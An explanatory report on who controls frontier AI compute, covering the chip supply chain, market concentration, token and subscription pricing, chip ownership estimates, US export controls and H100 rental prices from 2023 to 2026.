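# Who can use frontier AI: concentrated computing power, metered pricing and access to the strongest models

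## How computing power becomes an AI service, and the ways it is sold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The organisations that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and so does running it whenever people use it. The industry calls this computing power "compute" and measures it by how many chips there are and how powerful they are.

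Few firms make AI chips, and a few large companies own most of them. Nearly everyone else pays a firm that owns or rents computing power to use a frontier model. Who owns computing power and how they sell it therefore affects what people pay for AI, whether they can get it at all, and who has a say over what the models do.

### From the chip to the answer

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to explain an error message, the answer is the end product of a long chain of sales. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) traced most of that chain for the Bank of Italy in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

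An AI service starts with a firm that designs accelerators, chips built for the calculations AI needs. Those calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which thousands of small processing units can carry out in parallel. Nvidia is the leading designer, and its accelerators are called GPUs. Google designs TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

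Most chip designers have no factory and pay a manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into racks. Data-centre owners buy the racks, supply power and cooling, and rent out the capacity, commonly by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The largest owners, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Carpinelli and colleagues use the term only for the three biggest sellers of cloud computing, and note that Meta's data centres mainly serve Meta. Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

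Large customers rarely pay the posted hourly rate. They negotiate contracts, often with a minimum yearly spend. Under a take-or-pay commitment, they owe the committed amount whether or not they use the capacity.

The developers OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres, so they rent compute, train models on it and sell the use of those models. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Its customers have made no comparable commitment, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time.

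The last seller is whoever makes the application. If a separate firm makes the coding assistant, it sends the programmer's question to the developer through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The firm pays the developer for the text processed and charges the programmer however it chooses. Often the developer sells the application too. Google covers almost the whole chain. It co-designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells the chatbot, and it also rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

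### Why ten times the use needs about ten times the chips

Developers use compute for training, which sets a model's numerical parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Because developers also run many experiments that never become products, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, prefers to divide compute into research and serving. He cited reports that about 60 percent goes to research. Research and serving draw on the same limited stock of chips, so a developer that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer for its next model.

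Inference gives AI a substantial marginal cost (the cost to the seller of serving one more unit), unlike earlier internet services such as email. An email provider can add a heavy user almost for free because storing and sending a few more messages takes very little machinery, but an AI model has to compute each answer afresh. According to Heim, if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

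That proportion holds for a given model on given chips. Better software and faster accelerators reduce the chip time an answer takes from year to year, and a provider can send easy questions to a smaller model. But a provider still can't take on ten times as many users overnight, the way a software company often could.

### Tokens and bills

A model takes in and produces text in tokens, pieces that are often part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of ten kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or four characters each. The API price is the listed price per million tokens, and it usually has three parts: one rate for input (everything sent to the model), a much lower one for cached input, and a higher one for output. OpenAI gives the sum for its business customers, which works for other developers too:

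charge = input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate

Output costs more partly because a model can process its input all at once but has to generate its answer one token after another.

In late November 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One of Anthropic's sample usage records shows 105 input tokens and 239 output tokens, which might be a short question and a reply of a paragraph or two. At those prices the input costs $0.00084 and the output $0.00956, about one cent in total. The same exchange would cost an eightieth as much on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model.

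In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2 rates, that costs a dollar, nearly a hundred times as much as the short question. The bill can also rise when a model reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting leaves the price per token unchanged but can increase the number of tokens.

Caching can lower the cost of a long conversation. Each new question is normally sent with the earlier text, and the provider can store its processing of that text instead of repeating it. Suppose a lawyer asks Fable 5.2 a series of questions about a contract of 100,000 tokens. Without caching, sending the contract costs 80 cents per question. With a five-minute cache, the contract costs $1.00 on the first question, because storing it carries a surcharge, and two cents on each further question within the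 time limit.

The price per word depends on how a model cuts text into tokens as well as on the price per token. Anthropic warned that the method it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A customer who moved to a model using that method could pay up to 35% more for the same document, even if the listed price per token stayed the same. Comparisons of different developers' token prices can mislead for the same reason.

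### Plans, allowances and limits

Metered pricing means charging by the amount used, usually per token. The programmer with the error message probably pays for a flat subscription instead, a monthly fee that does not rise with use. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, found that consumers and small businesses still mostly pay for AI this way, and called the plans highly subsidised.

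When a seller charges a flat fee but each additional use costs it money, its heaviest users can consume far more than they pay for. Software agents, which work through long tasks on their own, make this problem much worse. Sellers usually respond with rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use in a given period. Anthropic sets weekly limits on its individual plans and, for most subscribers, a further limit for each five-hour period. Metered customers also face rate limits. Anthropic sorts API users into tiers, each with its own cap on requests, and anyone who wants more than the top tier allows has to talk to the sales team.

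Some plans combine a subscription with metered pricing. The subscription may include a credit allowance, which is an amount of use, stated in money, that runs down at metered rates. Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), and Anthropic lists $100 of monthly API credits with it. In August 2026, Anthropic's Enterprise plan for companies cost $20 per employee per month plus all usage at API prices, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, so the fixed fee covered little more than access.

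A chip shortage may not show up in listed prices, because developers can set rate limits instead of charging more. Heim's impression was that developers preferred to limit use so that everybody got something. Chips can then be very scarce while the listed price stays the same and customers wait longer.

### Counting sellers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small firms scores close to zero. The Department generally considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

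Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, and 10,000 / 1,000 is ten. The market with 3,800 points is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal firms. If its two smaller firms merged, the index would rise to 5,000, equivalent to two equal firms.

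The result depends heavily on which market is measured. Chip design, chip ownership and the sale of AI models each have their own HHI, and a low HHI in one market doesn't help a customer whose options are limited by concentration in another.

### Too few chips or too few sellers

A high price can have two different causes, as a hypothetical market shows. Suppose an accelerator costs its owner $1 an hour to run. Customers would rent 400 accelerators at $1 an hour, and 100 fewer for each $1 increase in the hourly price.

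| Hourly rent | Accelerators customers want | Owners' hourly income above running cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 400 | $0 |
| $2 | 300 | $300 |
| $3 | 200 | $400 |
| $4 | 100 | $300 |

Suppose only 200 accelerators exist, twenty rival owners have ten each, and nobody can get more this year. Customers outbid one another until the rent reaches $3 an hour, where demand matches the stock. The $2 above running cost is scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists because supply cannot grow fast enough, even when sellers compete. None of the owners is holding machines back to raise the rent, since switching one off would lose its owner $2 an hour and gain about nine cents on the other nine combined.

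Now suppose there are 400 accelerators and one company owns them all. It could serve everyone at $1, but it earns the most by charging $3 and leaving half its machines idle. Here the extra $2 comes from market power, a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level because buyers have few alternatives.

Customers in both markets pay $3 and rent 200 accelerators, so they cannot tell from the price alone which market they are in. The two markets need different remedies. In the market with twenty owners, another 200 chips would lower the rent to $1. Breaking up those owners would achieve nothing. The monopolist could keep charging $3 even with another 200 chips, but competition from rivals would bring its price down. A legal ceiling of $1 would lead the monopolist to rent out its idle machines, but in the market with twenty owners, which has no spare chips, it would only create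 a queue.

The HHI does not settle the matter either, because markets with very different HHIs can have the same price. The index is 500 for the twenty owners and 10,000 for the monopolist, but a monopolist with only 200 accelerators would charge $3, as would twenty competitors with the same total stock. The monopolist may have only 200 because the factories were full or because it chose to order few. Idle machines and changes in rents when new chips arrive are useful evidence of which it was.

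The $1 leaves out what the owner paid for the chip, and a developer's cost of answering one question leaves out what it spent on training the model. The owner and the developer both have to earn that money back, so there would be some gap between price and marginal cost even with plenty of chips and sellers.

Real AI supply shows signs of both causes. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of the hardware industry as oligopolies, with few sellers, high profit margins and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Heim stresses that a chip manufacturer cannot afford a half-empty factory, so it hesitates to build before demand is certain. This keeps supply tight even if the manufacturer has no wish to overcharge. Prices further down the chain are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as Claude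 Fable 5.2. The two rivals may have matched each other's cuts, or neither may see a need to go lower.

### Using, running and deciding

Access to AI can mean using a model, running it, or controlling it. Using a model means sending it requests and getting answers. Running it means operating the computers that do its computation. Controlling it means deciding what it may do and for whom, which can be done by someone who neither uses nor runs it.

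The three can be separate, as they are with Claude models. Anthropic operates the models and sets the prices on one of Amazon's services, while Amazon operates them and bills the customer on another, Amazon Bedrock. The customer is a user in both cases. Amazon has influence through its control of computing capacity, but running the machines does not let it decide how Anthropic trains Claude on either service.

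An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Users who run the model themselves can also retrain it, so they make many of the decisions about it that the developer would otherwise make.

The developer of a closed model keeps that power and uses it after the sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and that security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. OpenAI lists a cybersecurity model, gpt-6-cyber, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, but customers need OpenAI's approval to buy access, under a programme named Trusted Access.

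## Who makes and who owns the world's AI chips

Several industries help supply an AI accelerator, and most have fewer sellers than the market for AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared their concentration using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The steps in making a chip score higher than cloud services, at 1,410, or the use of frontier models, at about 1,150. Both of those figures are below the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. The frontier-model figure is based on traffic through a single service, OpenRouter.

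| Step | Leading share in 2025 | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, 92% | none for firms | – |
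| Accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | none | – |

### From design software to a finished chip

Engineers use design software to lay out circuits with billions of transistors, and a factory prints those circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest features require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TSMC manufactures nearly all the world's AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

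The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory that sits beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce exactly the memory score of 4,174. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of unnamed rivals' shares, which could add at most 100 points.

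The 92 percent for manufacture is harder to compare with the other figures because it describes a country and comes from a 2021 source. Nvidia's 86 percent comes from analysts' estimates, and squaring it would give an index of at least 7,396 for accelerators. But Nvidia's share depends a lot on what is counted. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI credits Nvidia with about half of those chips and over 66 percent of the computing power in use. That share of computing power would mean an index of at least 4,356. Counting only chips on open sale would give Nvidia a larger share, because it would exclude the TPUs that go straight into Google's own data centres.

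### Why another index is so much lower

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of only 540 for AI computing and hardware (printed as 0.054, on a scale that ends at 1), equivalent to about 18 equal companies. The researchers used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from news articles, press releases and company blogs. A company's share is its part of all these relationships, counted month by month, so an order worth billions of dollars counts no more than a small partnership announced in the same month.

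This matters a lot for a company like TSMC, which has enormous sales but fairly few direct customers. In a ranking by links between clusters of the network, TSMC came eighth in AI computing with 27 links, behind AMD with 48 and Nvidia with 165, even though it makes both companies' chips.

Customers also count as part of the market here, which lowers the index further. Suppose a monopolist supplies 100 firms and has one relationship with each. Each relationship counts once for the supplier and once for the customer, so the monopolist has a 50% share and each customer has 0.5%. The index would be 50² + 100 × 0.5² = 2,525, while an index based on sales would be 10,000.

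Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Even without such weights, the best-connected tenth of the 740 companies in their hardware network hold 85.5 percent of the relationships. Their map shows which companies deal with each other, but the index of 540 doesn't mean that a buyer of AI chips can choose among 18 comparable suppliers.

### Why new capacity takes years

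Expanding one step of AI chip production does little good unless the others keep up. If factories could make processors for ten million chips a year but had memory for only seven million, they could finish only seven million. Epoch AI identifies advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023. TSMC has most of the advanced wafer capacity and essentially controls the packaging.

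A new factory for advanced chips takes years to build, equip and tune until enough of the chips on each wafer work. It also needs ASML's EUV machines, which weigh around 165 tons and contain parts that few firms can make. ASML can't quickly double its output because its suppliers would have to expand first.

Memory makers face much the same delay with new plants. They can convert existing production lines sooner, but that leaves less memory for phones, cars and game consoles, whose makers also paid more for it in 2025 because of demand for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, a Micron executive in December 2025 called the gap between demand and supply the largest in 25 years in the industry. Packaging plants are quicker to build than chip factories, but TSMC has nearly all the experience with the packaging method used for AI chips.

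Selling another licence for chip design software does not require a new factory, so scarcity cannot explain a high price. A newcomer would still need years to write tools that work reliably with each factory's process, which protects the three leading firms from competition.

Finished chips need electricity, and a company without power for its chips has to leave them in a warehouse. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years, according to Akimitsu.

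Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that investment further up the supply chain was rising because GPUs and memory were in short supply. Investment would be expected to rise if scarcity were pushing prices up, but the increase doesn't rule out market power, since TSMC decides largely alone how fast packaging capacity grows and may prefer to expand cautiously.

How much a bottleneck raises the price of a chip depends on the input's share of the chip's cost. For small changes, the rule is:

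percentage rise in the product's cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in the input's price

Memory is the most expensive component of a chip, so its price matters a great deal. If memory made up 40 percent of a chip's cost, a 25 percent rise in memory prices would add 10 percent to that cost. Akimitsu uses the same calculation to argue that raw materials are a different kind of risk. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. A chip contains so little gallium that even a large price rise would barely change the chip's cost, but losing the supply altogether could stop production.

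### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Their figures imply that in 2024 about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from Microsoft, 11 percent from Meta, and 8 percent each from Amazon and Google.

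Epoch AI checks these figures against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13 percent.

An estimate of chip ownership based on spending also has to allow for discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, so they get more chips per dollar. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as their spending would buy at the average price. With half the market and a 10 percent discount, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, so they get about 6 percent more chips.

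Epoch AI uses different methods to estimate what other owners hold. CoreWeave publishes chip counts and power capacity, which imply that it held roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For the developer xAI, Epoch AI relies on estimates of the capacity of xAI's data centres in Memphis. It counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all the chips they each designed, up to the end of 2025.

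Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Its chips were equivalent to about 5 million H100s, with TPUs accounting for almost 4 million of that total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

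These shares limit how low or high the HHI for chip ownership can be. The five hyperscalers together would contribute about 1,150 points if the four besides Google split their 46 percent evenly, and about 1,700 if the split were as uneven as possible with Google still the largest owner. Smaller owners would add little. Chip ownership is therefore much less concentrated than packaging or memory. But a customer looking to rent chips has fewer options than the index suggests, because Meta has no cloud division and the other four use some of their chips themselves.

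Universities and governments own little of this computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems built since 2019, reports that companies' share of total performance grew rapidly while the share held by governments and academia shrank. A university that wants to work with very large models increasingly has to rent computing power from a company.

The estimates leave out several things that matter for access. Epoch AI counts chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's, even if OpenAI is the only user. The estimates do not show which country a chip is in, or account for the outside investors who co-own some of the data centres. They exclude Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, but can include chips weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

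The H100-equivalent also has limits, because it compares only peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for inference. Two stocks of chips that are equal in H100-equivalents may therefore serve very different numbers of users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in H100-equivalents grew only 2.6-fold.

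### Where the figures of 60, 66 and 71 percent come from

The five hyperscalers' 71 percent share covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own around 60 percent of Nvidia's chips. Their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon keep the chips they design. Nvidia's chips provide two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so the hyperscalers' 60 percent of those chips comes to about 40 percent of the world total. Google's TPUs add almost 20 percentage points, and Amazon's own chips and the hyperscalers' purchases from AMD add more.

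The 66 percent comes from another version of the estimate for all chips. In that version, published in its newsletter, Epoch AI put the five's share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The other version shows a rise from 63 to 71 percent. Both of its figures are higher, so the gap reflects a different calculation rather than a surge in purchases. Such revisions are normal for estimates that rest on so many assumptions. For example, Epoch AI has corrected a bug that used too high a price for Nvidia's chips in 2024 and 2025 and so counted too few of them. Akimitsu's 63 percent for the three largest cloud companies is a share of cloud revenue, and it matches Epoch AI's figure for early 2024 only by coincidence.

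The ownership data stop at the end of 2025. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they omit more than half of what existed by December 2026. Google's share may have risen since the data end. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, although some went to outside buyers. Nvidia's sales suggest that the five hyperscalers' combined share may have fallen, at least at the beginning of the year. They accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, a smaller share than before.

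By August 2026, hyperscalers had also committed nearly $2 trillion to secure future supplies of hardware and memory, with Google and Microsoft committing the most (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). Hyperscalers probably still own most of the world's AI computing power, and smaller buyers will have to compete for the supply not covered by these contracts.

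### Whether rival chips weaken Nvidia

Google's TPUs have become a real alternative to Nvidia's chips for the largest customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that buyers benefit from TPUs even before using them, presumably because having an alternative helps them negotiate a better price from Nvidia. In September 2026, the chief executive of Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, said the newest one matched or surpassed Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the orders suggest that customers take TPUs seriously. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026.

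AMD sells its accelerators to anyone, and OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of them, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Anthropic runs Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it rents them. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was preparing to sell chips as well, according to Accept All's *Chips & compute*.

So far these alternatives have helped the cloud companies at least as much as they have hurt Nvidia. Google and Amazon save money by using their own chips and earn rent from developers who want to avoid Nvidia. Even AMD's chips went mostly to hyperscalers. Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent, according to an analyst estimate that Epoch AI considers on the high side. A small company that rents chips by the hour benefits only if the cloud company passes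 on its savings.

Nvidia has an interest in keeping the hyperscalers from becoming too powerful as buyers. It supports neoclouds and invests directly in some of them, which makes the rental market more competitive by giving customers more companies to rent from. But the neoclouds still depend on Nvidia for chips, so this doesn't give anyone another chip supplier.

A choice of chip designs may let a buyer bargain for a lower price, but it does little to increase the world's total supply, at least in the short run. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all need wafers and packaging from TSMC, and memory from the same three firms. If Google gets more packaging capacity this year, there is less for Nvidia unless TSMC expands. Google reportedly had to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough of its own TPUs.

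### China as a partly separate market

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest US hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI. That figure covers only official purchases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would bring China's share to roughly 8 to 10 percent. According to a separate estimate from customs records, about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States.

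Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

US export controls are a major reason. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for Chinese customers, but the US government tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, one of those versions. It partly loosened them later that year and approved licences for the stronger H200, but Nvidia had not begun shipping it by January 2026. A Chinese firm therefore can't legally get the best chips just by offering more money. As of early 2026,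 US rules still allowed it to rent them in data centres abroad. Epoch AI does not count such rentals as Chinese computing power.

Huawei has filled part of the gap with its Ascend chips, and over the year to early 2026 it overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its chips stay mostly in China. They are slower and less cost-effective than American ones, and buyers elsewhere could face US penalties for using them. So Huawei's growth gives Chinese customers another supplier but does little to lower Nvidia's prices in the rest of the world.

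The separation is incomplete because the Chinese industry still needs foreign equipment and memory, which the United States and its allies also control. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an unusually large share, went to buyers other than the four main American chip designers. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China has responded by restricting exports of raw materials. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu.

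## The price of renting an H100 chip, 2023 to 2026

The H100 is the Nvidia accelerator on which the H100-equivalent is based, and its rental price is a good guide to how supply affects what buyers pay. The chip has not changed since Nvidia released it in 2022, so a higher rent does not reflect a better product. Under a one-year contract, the hourly price of an H100 rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

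SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a longer price history. In this selection, on-demand means renting by the hour at a posted price, and the composite index combines several kinds of rental prices. Ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
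| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

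After the shortage of 2023, rental companies received more chips than they could easily rent out, so they cut prices to keep them in use before the next generation arrived. Amazon lowered its H100 price by about 44 percent in June 2025, according to a price comparison by IntuitionLabs. Most observers expected rents to keep falling because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

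Demand for H100s held up in late 2025, as people used AI agents and open-weight models more. In January 2026 memory prices jumped, and server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some rental companies then delayed or abandoned purchases, which left fewer new machines to rent. By March, H100s were nearly impossible to find for any length of contract. The price of a one-year rental contract rose back to its spring 2024 level, still about a fifth below the 2023 level.

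### Why one chip has several prices

Renting an H100 has usually cost least when the customer commits to a longer rental. Customers on one-year contracts negotiate a price and typically pay 25 percent in advance. On-demand customers can leave at any time, so providers charge them more to cover hours when the chip may sit idle. Spot customers rent spare capacity at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can usually reclaim the capacity at short notice.

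Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, and do so only when too many machines are idle or all of them are rented. On-demand H100s therefore cost $2.20 to $3.00 from October to January, and then sold out. The shortage did not show in posted prices before then.

The composite index did not show the increase either. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while one-year contract prices rose 38 percent. SemiAnalysis calculates the index every hour from prices at hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, giving the most weight to hyperscalers. It rejects implausible jumps and blends in contract surveys gradually. These methods make the index hard to distort, but probably also slow to reflect a change that starts in private negotiations.

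The one-year index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against actual transactions, including some that it arranges itself. This gives it access to prices that aren't posted online, but arranging transactions also makes the firm a participant in the market it measures.

The Ornn Compute Price Index gives daily values for the spot market, where buyers compete for leftover capacity. On that index, the price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The one-year H100 price barely changed between March and April. The difference comes partly from the chip and partly from the type of rental, so the two indexes don't measure the same shortage.

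Expectations matter as well. In April 2026 some long contracts cost more than on-demand capacity because companies were paying extra to secure future supply, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the data firm Silicon Data's price curve. By October the most expensive contracts were the short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data-centre builders earn per megawatt of capacity. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 Blackwell chips, or 480 per megawatt, which allows a rough conversion to hourly rents:

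| Buyer's commitment | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Approximate rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| *Cost of building, spread over five years* | *$8.6–11.4 million* | *$2.05–2.70* |

The builders signed these contracts at different times and for different equipment, so length explains only part of the gap. But a seller has a good reason to accept a much lower price on a five-year contract, because it can borrow against it. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt carries 7 percent interest because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Investors buying its plain bonds want 15 to 16 percent.

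### Rents at the end of 2026

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of neocloud transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate, from 36 listings, was $3.53, or 29 percent more. March's $2.35 came from a different index, so it isn't directly comparable with the $2.74, but the October figure doesn't suggest that the spring increase had reversed.

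Newer chips cost far more to rent. On November 28, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour by an implied-price measure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), almost exactly the rent implied by the three-to-six-month contracts above. The B300, a stronger Blackwell chip, cost $10.85. The H100's price had also risen over the week.

Other reports from the same period suggest the opposite. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that built up within weeks. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some AI startups may have committed to more capacity than they could use.

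Both sets of reports may be right. If providers change posted prices only after their machines have sat idle for a while, a surplus will show up first as unsold servers, just as the shortage showed up first as sold-out ones. The surplus may also be limited to certain chips and sellers. SpaceX's old price was well above the index for either Blackwell chip, so its cut brought it roughly into line with the market. The weekly rise in H100 rents does little to rule out a surplus, but a few weeks of unsold servers are only weak evidence that one will last.

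### What an H100 costs its owner

A single H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that rents out GPUs. The price does not include a server. Suppose an owner pays $30,000 for the card and another $10,000 for its share of the server and network. It borrows the full $40,000 at 7 percent and repays the loan over five years, after which the chip is worth nothing. The yearly payment on a loan *P* at interest rate *r* over *n* years is:

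payment = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

The yearly loan payment is about $9,756. If customers rent the chip 80 percent of the time, they pay for 7,008 hours a year, so the owner must charge $1.39 an hour to cover the loan. Electricity adds 10 cents an hour (1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour), and space, staff and repairs add 30 cents, for a total of $1.79.

Everything except the card's price is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to several of them:

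| Assumption changed | Cost per rented hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.79 |
| Interest at 15 percent | $2.10 |
| Useful life of four years | $2.09 |
| Useful life of six years | $1.60 |
| Rented 60 percent of the time | $2.26 |

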